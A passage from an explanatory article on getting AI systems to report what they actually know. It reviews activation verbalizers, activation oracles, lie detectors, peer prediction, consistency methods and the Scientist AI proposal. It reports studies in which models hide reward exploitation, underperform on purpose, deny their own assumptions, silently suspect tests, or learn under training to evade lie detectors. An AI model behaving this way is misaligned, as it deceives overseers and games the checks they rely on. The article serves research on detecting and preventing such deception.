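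To prevent this, Anthropic's researchers first trained both modules on ordinary summaries. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 short pieces of text, without any activations, and asked it to describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The words get their usual meanings from these summaries, which therefore serve partly as labels. The researchers also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

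Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then checked the descriptions for a secret code by paraphrasing them, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. But the test would not reveal a verbalizer that consistently wrote "safe" for "stolen", because the reconstructor could undo the swap just as well in French.

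The descriptions also contain many plain errors. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

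### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it began its reply in Russian. This helped the researchers find faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

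In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer is 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and a separate method of tracing the network's computation supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

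The audit also found signs that the model often suspected it was being tested without saying so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any token showed this suspicion. They counted more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. They counted 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions.

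Nobody can observe what the model believed about being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect that belief. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a pattern associated with testing, and fell when they pushed them away. These results support using the method for comparisons, but a reading of 20% does not mean that the model assigned a 20% chance to being tested. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, suspicion appeared more often in the model's output than in the descriptions.

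The evidence was stronger for a smaller model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in its scoring system and to hide this. AI auditors that could read the descriptions could identify the cause of its behaviour without seeing its training data. This worked only with descriptions of activations from the right part of the network. Descriptions based on a later layer mentioned the model's individual habits but not their cause.

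For now, the method suits audits better than training objectives. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so applying it to everything a model produces during a large training run would take too much compute. Errors in the descriptions would also carry over into a reward based on them.

### Asking questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. Someone could give it activations from the vault's agent and ask, "Is the diamond still there?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples of three kinds:

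- Questions about hidden instructions. A chatbot has instructions to talk like a pirate, say, and the oracle has to describe its tone from the activations.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

These labels are easy to produce because the researchers know what the text contains. They hope the oracle will learn a general skill and can then report things that appear nowhere in the text. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. It also did better than such methods at recovering secret instructions, scoring 59% against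 52%.

These are real gains, since nobody had trained the oracle on secret-keeping models. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often gives wrong answers, and because they did not train it to express uncertainty, it answers even when it has little evidence. A question can also suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built similar oracles, simple changes of wording changed the oracles' scores by about 10%. Like the SmartVault's reporter, an oracle trained on questions that people can answer might describe either the theft or what a person would conclude from the footage.

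One response is to ask only questions that a program can answer. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) proposes training an overseer to predict the results of experiments on another model. For example, to find out whether that model underperforms when it suspects a test, a program could give it 20 tasks marked "safety evaluation" and the same tasks unmarked, then compare the quality of its answers. Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be wrong, because the label is whatever the program returns.

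This is true of the program's output, though not always of what people take that output to mean. In Steinhardt's example, another language model judges the quality of the answers, and it can make mistakes. The approach also suits questions about a model better than questions about the world. Developers can run a program to see how an agent behaves when they alter its activations, but no program running on their computers can return the location of a diamond that none of their instruments can detect.

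### Testing lie detectors on models that lie

Developers wouldn't need to know where the diamond is if a detector only had to detect when an agent says something it doesn't believe. To test such a detector, researchers need models that actually lie. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the phrase without any belief about the sky. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed seven families of models that researchers had trained to secretly misbehave, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

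So they trained 13 of their own, using seven kinds of secret and two versions of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen language model. One combination was left out because it produced a model that didn't lie consistently enough to use. Some of the models made up academic citations or quietly promoted themselves. One kind deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. Another assumed that the user was a woman but denied making that assumption. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, this model used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", but when asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information.

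All 13 models reason in writing before they answer. During training, Cooney and colleagues kept only the examples in which this reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They then checked whether the models used the belief in new situations. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. The gender models acted on their assumption in 60% of new cases with the older Qwen version and 78% with the newer one. Many of the tasks could be done well without using the belief, so perfect scores were not to be expected.

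Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The *chain-of-thought judge* is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the written reasoning and the answer and rates how likely a lie is.
- The *Apollo probe* reads activations while the model gives its answer. It learned from true and false statements that came with instructions to be honest or to deceive.
- The *Did-You-Lie probe*, which was new, asks the model whether it lied in its last message. It ignores what the model replies and reads the activations behind the "yes" or "no".
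- The *unrelated-questions detector* asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the answer and measures how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on each.

The first test of the detectors used 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, that were instructed to lie about trivia. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging because it suggests that lying leaves clearer traces as models improve. The detectors did much worse on models that had learned during training to lie.

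| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained to lie | Ranking score, instructed → trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. A coin toss scores 0.5, so two of these detectors had become almost useless. The ranking score measures how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers, regardless of the cut-off. It fell less, which suggests that the probes still carried some information but that a cut-off chosen on ordinary conversations no longer suited them. Cut-offs had caused trouble before, when Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in the published code for the Apollo probe and the share of lies it caught in the original tests fell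 from at least 96% to 73%.

To find out why performance had dropped, they also gave the untrained Qwen models written instructions to keep the gender secret. The Apollo and unrelated-questions detectors did badly on these models too, so apparently neither can detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85, so the training itself probably caused its later drop.

The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the trained liars, far above the others, but the comparison was unfair. The judge reads the model's reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples whose reasoning stated the secret. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the judge would perform on models whose written reasoning leaves out what they know.

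Every test of this kind has a similar problem. It can include only lies that researchers already know how to expose, because otherwise they could not show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. The 13 models were also closely related, and none had been trained against a detector. Cooney and colleagues still think lie detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but not yet as support for a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a harmful goal".

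### When the detector's verdict becomes part of the reward

Once a detector affects the reward, training can make the model more honest or better at getting past the detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when each happens. They assembled 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks its AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened lately.

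They trained a probe on 5% of the conversations, using correct labels, and used it to help simulated labellers who preferred a lie unless the probe flagged it. An unnoticed lie earned 2 points, the truth earned 1 and a flagged lie lost 1. If the probe caught a share $t$ of lies at random, a lie would earn on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t,$$

which is less than the truth earns once $t$ is above one third. In practice, a much better probe was not good enough. When the model learned by trying out its own replies, probes that caught less than about 70% of lies led to models that deceived in more than 85% of their replies.

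The calculation fails because the probe's misses follow a pattern the model can learn, rather than occurring at random. A model that learns which lies go unnoticed earns 2 points each time it tells one. Even if the probe missed only one kind of lie, a dishonest policy would still get the highest score.

Training nevertheless produced mostly honest models when the probe caught more than about 90% of lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to an honest starting point. Learning from a fixed set of replies, without trying out new ones, also kept deception below 25% for probes of realistic accuracy. The penalty changes which policy scores highest, because moving away from honesty lowers the model's reward. Under the other two conditions, the dishonest policy still scores highest but is harder for training to find.

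This may not carry over to the strongest models. Cundy and Gleave used models with at most 8 billion parameters, which were fairly honest to begin with. They expect larger models to learn from fewer undetected lies, and they note that developers of leading reasoning models tend to use weaker penalties. They recommend keeping another detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one that affects its reward.

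Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and used probe scores directly as a reward to train a 12-billion-parameter model to make fewer false claims in long answers. When one probe flagged a doubtful claim, the model could keep, withdraw or correct it, and other probes scored how well it did so. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, while the trained model on its own made 10% fewer. Most of the complete system's reduction came from corrections it inserted while the model was writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful.

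Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned to fool the probes. One precaution was to run the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change how the copy processed the text. The trained model could influence the score only through what it wrote. The researchers caution that the model might still learn to fool the probes with longer training.

The probes' labels came from a stronger model that could search the web, so the probes were a cheap substitute for a check that was already possible. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800 instead of an estimated $344,000, but this saving does not extend the check to facts that no search can find. Also, if the trained model learns to work out something that the frozen copy never could, the copy's activations will not reveal it.

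A detector may be more useful for deciding which answers to check. Suppose the vault's agent always agrees with the camera, and a detector flags 80% of its false answers and 5% of its true ones. In 1,000 cases, the camera shows a diamond 930 times, including 30 concealed thefts. Among those 930 cases, the detector flags 24 of the thefts and 45 honest answers. If the developers open the 69 flagged vaults, they find 24 thefts, while opening 69 of the 930 at random would reveal about two. They can then score the answers for the opened vaults by whether the diamond is there, so a false alarm doesn't lower an honest answer's score. The agent still gets full marks for its answers about the other six thefts, so the developers should also open a few unflagged vaults at random to check whether the detector has started to miss more.

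## Rewarding agreement, consistency or prediction instead of truth

Probes and lie detectors still need somebody to label at least some statements correctly. Other objectives avoid this by scoring an answer on how well it matches another reporter's answer, fits with the model's other answers, or follows from data the developers already hold. Developers can compute these scores without knowing where the diamond is, but they need a reason to expect the true answer to score best.

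### Paying reporters to agree

*Peer prediction* scores people's reports by comparing them with one another. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for cases such as product reviews, where nobody can check whether a reviewer is sincere. The simplest scheme, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls *output agreement*, pays a reporter for each question they answer the same way as another reporter.

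Suppose two people answer a yes-or-no question, and each answer is equally likely to be true. Each person privately gets a hint that is right 80% of the time, and one person's hint being wrong makes the other's no more likely to be wrong. If both report their hints honestly, they agree when both hints are right or both are wrong:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68.$$

If one of them reverses their hint while the other stays honest, the two agree only 32% of the time. Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither person can gain by changing strategy alone. But always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, and two people who do that agree 100% of the time.

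Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to penalise this blind agreement. They used the reporters' answers to many questions and subtracted a measure of how often the reporters would agree anyway. A simple version is

$$\text{score} = \Pr(\text{match on the same question}) - \Pr(\text{match on unrelated questions}).$$

Honest answers to two unrelated questions match half the time, so answering honestly scores $0.68 - 0.50 = 0.18$, while always saying "yes" scores $1 - 1 = 0$.

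According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), no strategy scores higher than honesty under this kind of scheme when there are two possible answers. If both people reversed every hint, they would also score 0.18, so someone still has to work out which way round the answers are. The same paper extends the idea to questions with more than two answers. The designer then has to know which pairs of answers tend to occur together, as *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains, or estimate this from many reports.

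### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) works with a single question. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score for answer } k = \ln \frac{\text{share of people who gave } k}{\text{average predicted share for } k}.$$

The average here is a geometric mean. People also earn points for accurate predictions, under a proper scoring rule.

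This can reward a minority for being right. Suppose a thief has left a replica in the vault and 100 people report whether the diamond is still there. All 100 see the camera picture, and 30 chosen at random also see the floor sensor. If everyone is honest, 70 people say "present" and 30 say "gone".

The 70 think there is a 3.2% chance of a theft, in which case 30% of people would say "gone", so they predict a "gone" share of about 1%. The 30 know about the theft and predict 30%. The geometric mean of all the predictions is about 2.7%. "Gone" therefore scores $\ln(0.30/0.027) \approx 2.4$, while "present" scores about $-0.24$. The people who can see the sensor do best by reporting the theft, even though nobody opens the vault.

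The scheme assumes that the population is large, that people share the same background beliefs and reason well about what others will say, and that the 30 expect one another to be honest.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

That last assumption is the weak point of training AI systems this way. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on the same human judgements, could both have become evaluation simulators. They would then agree without communicating.

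Suppose the developers train two copies of the vault's agent on the score that subtracts agreement across unrelated cases. Both copies receive the camera picture and the floor sensor's reading.

| What the two agents report | Match on the same case | Match on unrelated cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report the floor sensor | 100% | 82% | 0.18 |
| Both report what the camera shows | 100% | 87% | 0.13 |
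| One reports the sensor, the other the camera | 97% | 84% | 0.126 |
| Both always say "present" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both say "gone" whenever the clock shows an odd minute | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

(The 0.18 in the first row matches the earlier example only by coincidence.)

Two honest agents score higher than two that follow the camera. But if both follow the camera and only one becomes honest, that agent's score falls from 0.130 to 0.126. Training that improves one agent at a time could therefore leave both following the camera.

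Honest answers scored higher than answers based on the camera here only because the camera misses thefts, so agents relying on it answer "gone" less often. When two agents always agree, their score depends only on how evenly they divide their answers between "present" and "gone". Agents that simulated a nervous evaluator who judged the diamond gone in 20% of cases would score 0.32. Agents that based their answers on the clock would score 0.50, even though those answers would give no information about the diamond.

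*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies this problem in human graders, who could coordinate on something easy to observe instead of doing the work. It proposes checking a few reports against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. With some probability a grader's pay depends on agreeing with the trusted evaluation, and otherwise the grader gets a fixed payment. This simple scheme gave stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction schemes while using the trusted evaluator less. For the vault, the equivalent is opening a few cases at random and scoring only those. If developers can do that, agreement between agents adds little.

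### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, which they call the expert, then estimates how likely one model's answer $A_t$ is, with and without seeing another model's answer $A_s$. The model that gave $A_s$ earns

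$$\ln \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln \Pr(A_t).$$

So the more an answer helps the expert predict other answers, the more it earns. In the example with the 80% hints, an honest reporter gains 0.31 when the answers match and loses 0.45 when they don't, an average gain of about 0.07. If everyone always says "yes", the expert learns nothing from one more "yes", and the reporter earns 0.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without using any correct answers. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter judge rate the answers directly worked less well.

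A larger gap in ability between the expert and the models it scored helped peer prediction, which makes the method useful to developers whose models have information they lack. When the deceptive models were 5–20 times larger than a judge, the judge's ratings were worse than random guesses at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

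But only one of the four models that supplied answers for the training experiment was trying to deceive anyone. It had been instructed to lie, so its answers stood out. Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium, and the one with the highest reward, if all the models share the same background beliefs. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, given enough models and experts. These theorems only cover a model that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues call models that lie together a challenging problem for further research. Models that have all learned to say what the same evaluator would believe are an example of that problem, even if they never conspire.

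### Looking for a direction that behaves like truth

A single model's statements also have to be consistent with each other. For example, exactly one of "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" must be true. In 2022 Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt used this fact to train a probe without labels, a method they called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS).

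They turned each question into a pair of statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They adjusted the activations so that the probe could not simply detect the word "yes". The probe then learned to give each statement a probability $p$ by minimising

$$\bigl[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

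The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to give wrong answers.

Many things other than truth also meet the two conditions. If a theft from the vault is concealed, a probe that tracks the floor sensor gives "present" a probability of 0 and "gone" a probability of 1, while a probe that tracks the camera gives them 1 and 0. Both probes have zero loss. A probe that tracked an unrelated fact, such as whether it was Tuesday, would also have zero loss.

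Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that this holds for any yes-or-no feature of the questions. In their experiments, when they added one of two random words to each question, the probes often learned to tell the two words apart instead of finding the correct answers. The feature CCS finds therefore depends on which features stand out in the activations.

### Labels that predict one another

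Newer methods ask for more than consistency between a statement and its negation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes *internal coherence maximization*, which looks for a whole set of labels that predict one another. The version for large datasets works like this:

1. A pretrained model labels all the examples itself.
2. Where the labels contradict each other, a program replaces them with the most probable labels that don't.
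3. The program divides the examples into groups, keeping any that could contradict each other in the same group.
4. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the *other* groups and uses that copy to relabel this one. It then removes any new contradictions.
5. It trains the model on the new labels and repeats the process from step 3.

A wrong label is likely to change in step 4 if the other labels point to a rule that it breaks.

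*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several others, including debate, have matched the results of training on correct labels. Many rules can fit the same data, so a learner needs some way to choose between them. The paper's explanation is that these methods choose the behaviour to which a pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole, which is also the behaviour that takes the fewest bits to describe using that model.

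If this explanation is right, the methods depend heavily on what the model has learned from human text and may do worse on facts that nobody has written down. The same paper calls the full process *semi-supervised* for this sort of reason, although the coherence step uses no labels.

In the vault, "follow the floor sensor" and "follow the camera" each give labels that predict one another perfectly. The coherence score can't distinguish the two rules, so the choice depends on which is more natural for the pretrained model. Tests by Canavan and colleagues, in which label-free methods tracked a character's opinion or a statement's political leaning, suggest that this choice can easily go wrong.

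### The "look consistent" game

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered penalising inconsistency so that training would favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The developers would run the same predictor on many inputs and compare the reporter's answers. Suppose two situations have nearly identical actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious to a person in only one of them. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that one, that suggests it is a human simulator.

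The inconsistency could also show up only in the statistics. Suppose the small vault's camera misses 10% of thefts on bright nights and 50% on dim ones, and thieves take the diamond on 10% of nights of each kind. An honest agent reports a theft 10% of the time whatever the light. An agent that follows the camera reports one 9% of the time on bright nights and 5% on dim ones. The developers might find it odd that reported thefts are less common on dim nights.

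Christiano and colleagues saw reason to hope that the new checks would make honesty the strategy that takes the least computation. Without the checks, the simulator only has to find the most convincing answer for each input separately. To pass them, it would also have to work out how it would answer on a huge number of other inputs, any of which the developers might pick for comparison.

Their counterexample is a reporter that plays the "look consistent game", giving whatever answers will pass the checks a person can apply. They suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. Cheating might also take little computation, because the checks depend mostly on how people think and need not get harder to pass as the predictor grows.

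In the vault, cheating is very easy. On dim nights the camera shows a diamond in 95 of 100 cases, so the agent picks 5 of those at random and says "gone". On bright nights the camera shows a diamond in 91 of 100 cases, and the agent says "gone" for 1 of those. It now reports a missing diamond 10% of the time in any light, but still misses nearly all of the concealed thefts. A better check might catch this agent, and Christiano and colleagues thought their argument was "very far from watertight". They left open the possibility that some consistency check would make honesty much easier than cheating.

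Some proposals in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest tried to detect the simulator by testing whether the reporter helps predict people in other tasks. A reporter that contains a model of a person should help, so developers could penalise any reporter that does. The counterexample is a simulator scrambled so thoroughly that it doesn't help with those tasks, because unscrambling it could be harder than building a good model of a person from scratch.

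### The Scientist AI

All of these objectives still reward a system for how its answers compare with other answers. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their *Scientist AI* would estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data. It would have no goals in the world and would not try to please anyone.

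The fullest account is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero released in the summer of 2026. Its starting point is that ordinary language models learn from text in which facts and claims look the same. A model trained to continue such text learns what people would say. The Scientist AI would instead learn from records of two kinds:

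- A *factual observation* states something directly measured, computed or proved.
- A *communication act* states that somebody said something, with the source and the date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

The second record is true even though the Flat Earth Society is wrong. Almost all ordinary text would go into the data in this form.

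The truth of each claim then becomes a latent variable, meaning one that the data don't record. To explain why somebody asserted $x$, the system has to assign a probability to "$x$ is true" as one possible part of the explanation. This gives the system practice at judging plain statements of fact in subjects where the data contain only what people have said.

To see why facts should earn a place in the explanation, suppose three guards report independently on the diamond, each right 80% of the time, with even odds beforehand. All three say "gone". If their reports had a common cause in whether the diamond was there, the probability of this would be

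$$0.5 \times 0.8^3 + 0.5 \times 0.2^3 = 0.26.$$

If the three reports were unrelated coin tosses, the probability of seeing them would be 0.125. They are twice as probable under the explanation that includes a fact about the diamond, and that explanation makes the theft about 98% probable.

The training target is the *posterior*, the probability that follows from the starting assumptions $P_0$ once the data $D$ are taken into account:

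$$P(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D).$$

Here $y$ is the statement and $x$ is the context the user adds. This target meets the constraint on training objectives because it depends on the data and not directly on the hidden fact. In the small vault, the right answer is 96.8% if the context is only a picture of a diamond. It is close to 0 if the context includes a floor reading of "gone". A system that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, but it has no separate policy for what to report.

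The last part of the design addresses the risk that a system rewarded in training for forecasts that come true might learn to make them come true. For example, a forecast that the guards will desert could cause them to desert. Training would therefore use only the fixed dataset, and developers would not choose between versions of the system based on what happened when people used them. They could still add those events to the data for a later system.

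### What the proofs cover

The paper proves two main results, and both depend heavily on their assumptions.

One result is that confident errors become rare. An answer counts as overconfident if, say, the system gives a statement more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%. The share of overconfident answers shrinks towards zero as training continues. The proof is short because it assumes that the system's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask. An overconfident answer is at least 5 percentage points off, so convergence eventually rules it out on those questions. The harder question is whether real training would converge in this way.

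The other concerns safety. A separate check, itself run by the predictor, withholds any answer that seems too likely to contribute to a harm the designers have specified. A predictor counts as *dangerous* if people using it with this check in place would still face too great an increase in the risk of that harm, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem says

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

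If all the randomly initialised predictors are grouped by approximate training loss, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

The paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either number in practice, so the theorem is useful only if there are good reasons to think both are small. The paper argues that $R$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. It imagines a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users by giving each of them 100 bad replies, all of which the safety check has to miss. If the misses were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability of missing all 10,000 replies would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

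The paper says that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. In the small vault, if an agent had an independent 1% chance of missing each of 30 concealed thefts, it would miss all 30 with probability $10^{-60}$. But an agent that follows one simple rule, copying the camera, misses all 30. Because these mistakes share a cause, they are not as rare as the calculation suggests.

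More therefore depends on the argument about $C$. Training never rewards the predictor for bringing about any outcome, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. That seems right for deliberate scheming. For an evaluation simulator, the question is whether keeping claims separate from facts removes the reward for copying what people think.

### The paper's answer to the ELK objection

*Safety from Honesty* responds to the objection that a system's answers need not reflect what it has worked out internally. It first argues that the system uses the same words for facts it has observed and facts it has to infer, so developers can ask for either. Whether the diamond is in the vault and whether a guard would say it is are different questions, and a human simulator answers the second when people ask the first.

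The system also has to reason partly in explicit statements. One component proposes statements that might explain the data, the predictor gives each a probability, and the system uses these probabilities to produce the final answer. A chain of reasoning that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would break the rules of probability somewhere, so training would penalise it.

The paper calls this a partial solution. The network might hold beliefs that it never expresses in statements, and the results on overconfidence don't rule this out. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. In the vault example, a system that has the floor reading and says "present, 97%" would be overconfident, which should become rare. A system that says "present, 60%" would not count as overconfident,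 although it would be hiding the theft from the owners. This may be acceptable for safety, because the owners could refuse any plan that leaves the diamond's fate so uncertain, but it wouldn't help someone who only wants to know where the diamond is.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. Their impossibility theorem applies only if two different policies do equally well in training. The Scientist AI's designers require an objective that can be minimised only by matching the posterior on every question in a vast set, so no other policy could do equally well. But nobody has shown how to build such an objective. Computing the posterior is infeasible, and real training would sample only some of the questions.

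Even with a perfect posterior, somebody would still have to make sure that "the diamond is in the vault" means the same thing to the system as to the owners. Suppose the three guards had all read the same mistaken memo. "The guards believe the diamond is gone" would then explain their reports just as well as "the diamond is gone". The paper argues that the system should settle on the right meaning because that meaning also has to fit measurements, translations, contradictions and reports from many other sources, and a twisted meaning would take longer to describe. This is plausible for diamonds, which people have measured and written about for centuries, but it is still an assumption, and the paper lists it as one.

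The paper reports no experiments and gives only a list of requirements for converting text into facts and claims. It suggests ways to test a working version, such as comparing answers to questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what somebody would say. The vault's developers could stage a theft that fools the camera, give the system the floor reading, and ask whether the diamond is safe and what a guard watching the screen would say. The system should answer that the diamond is gone and that the guard would call it safe.
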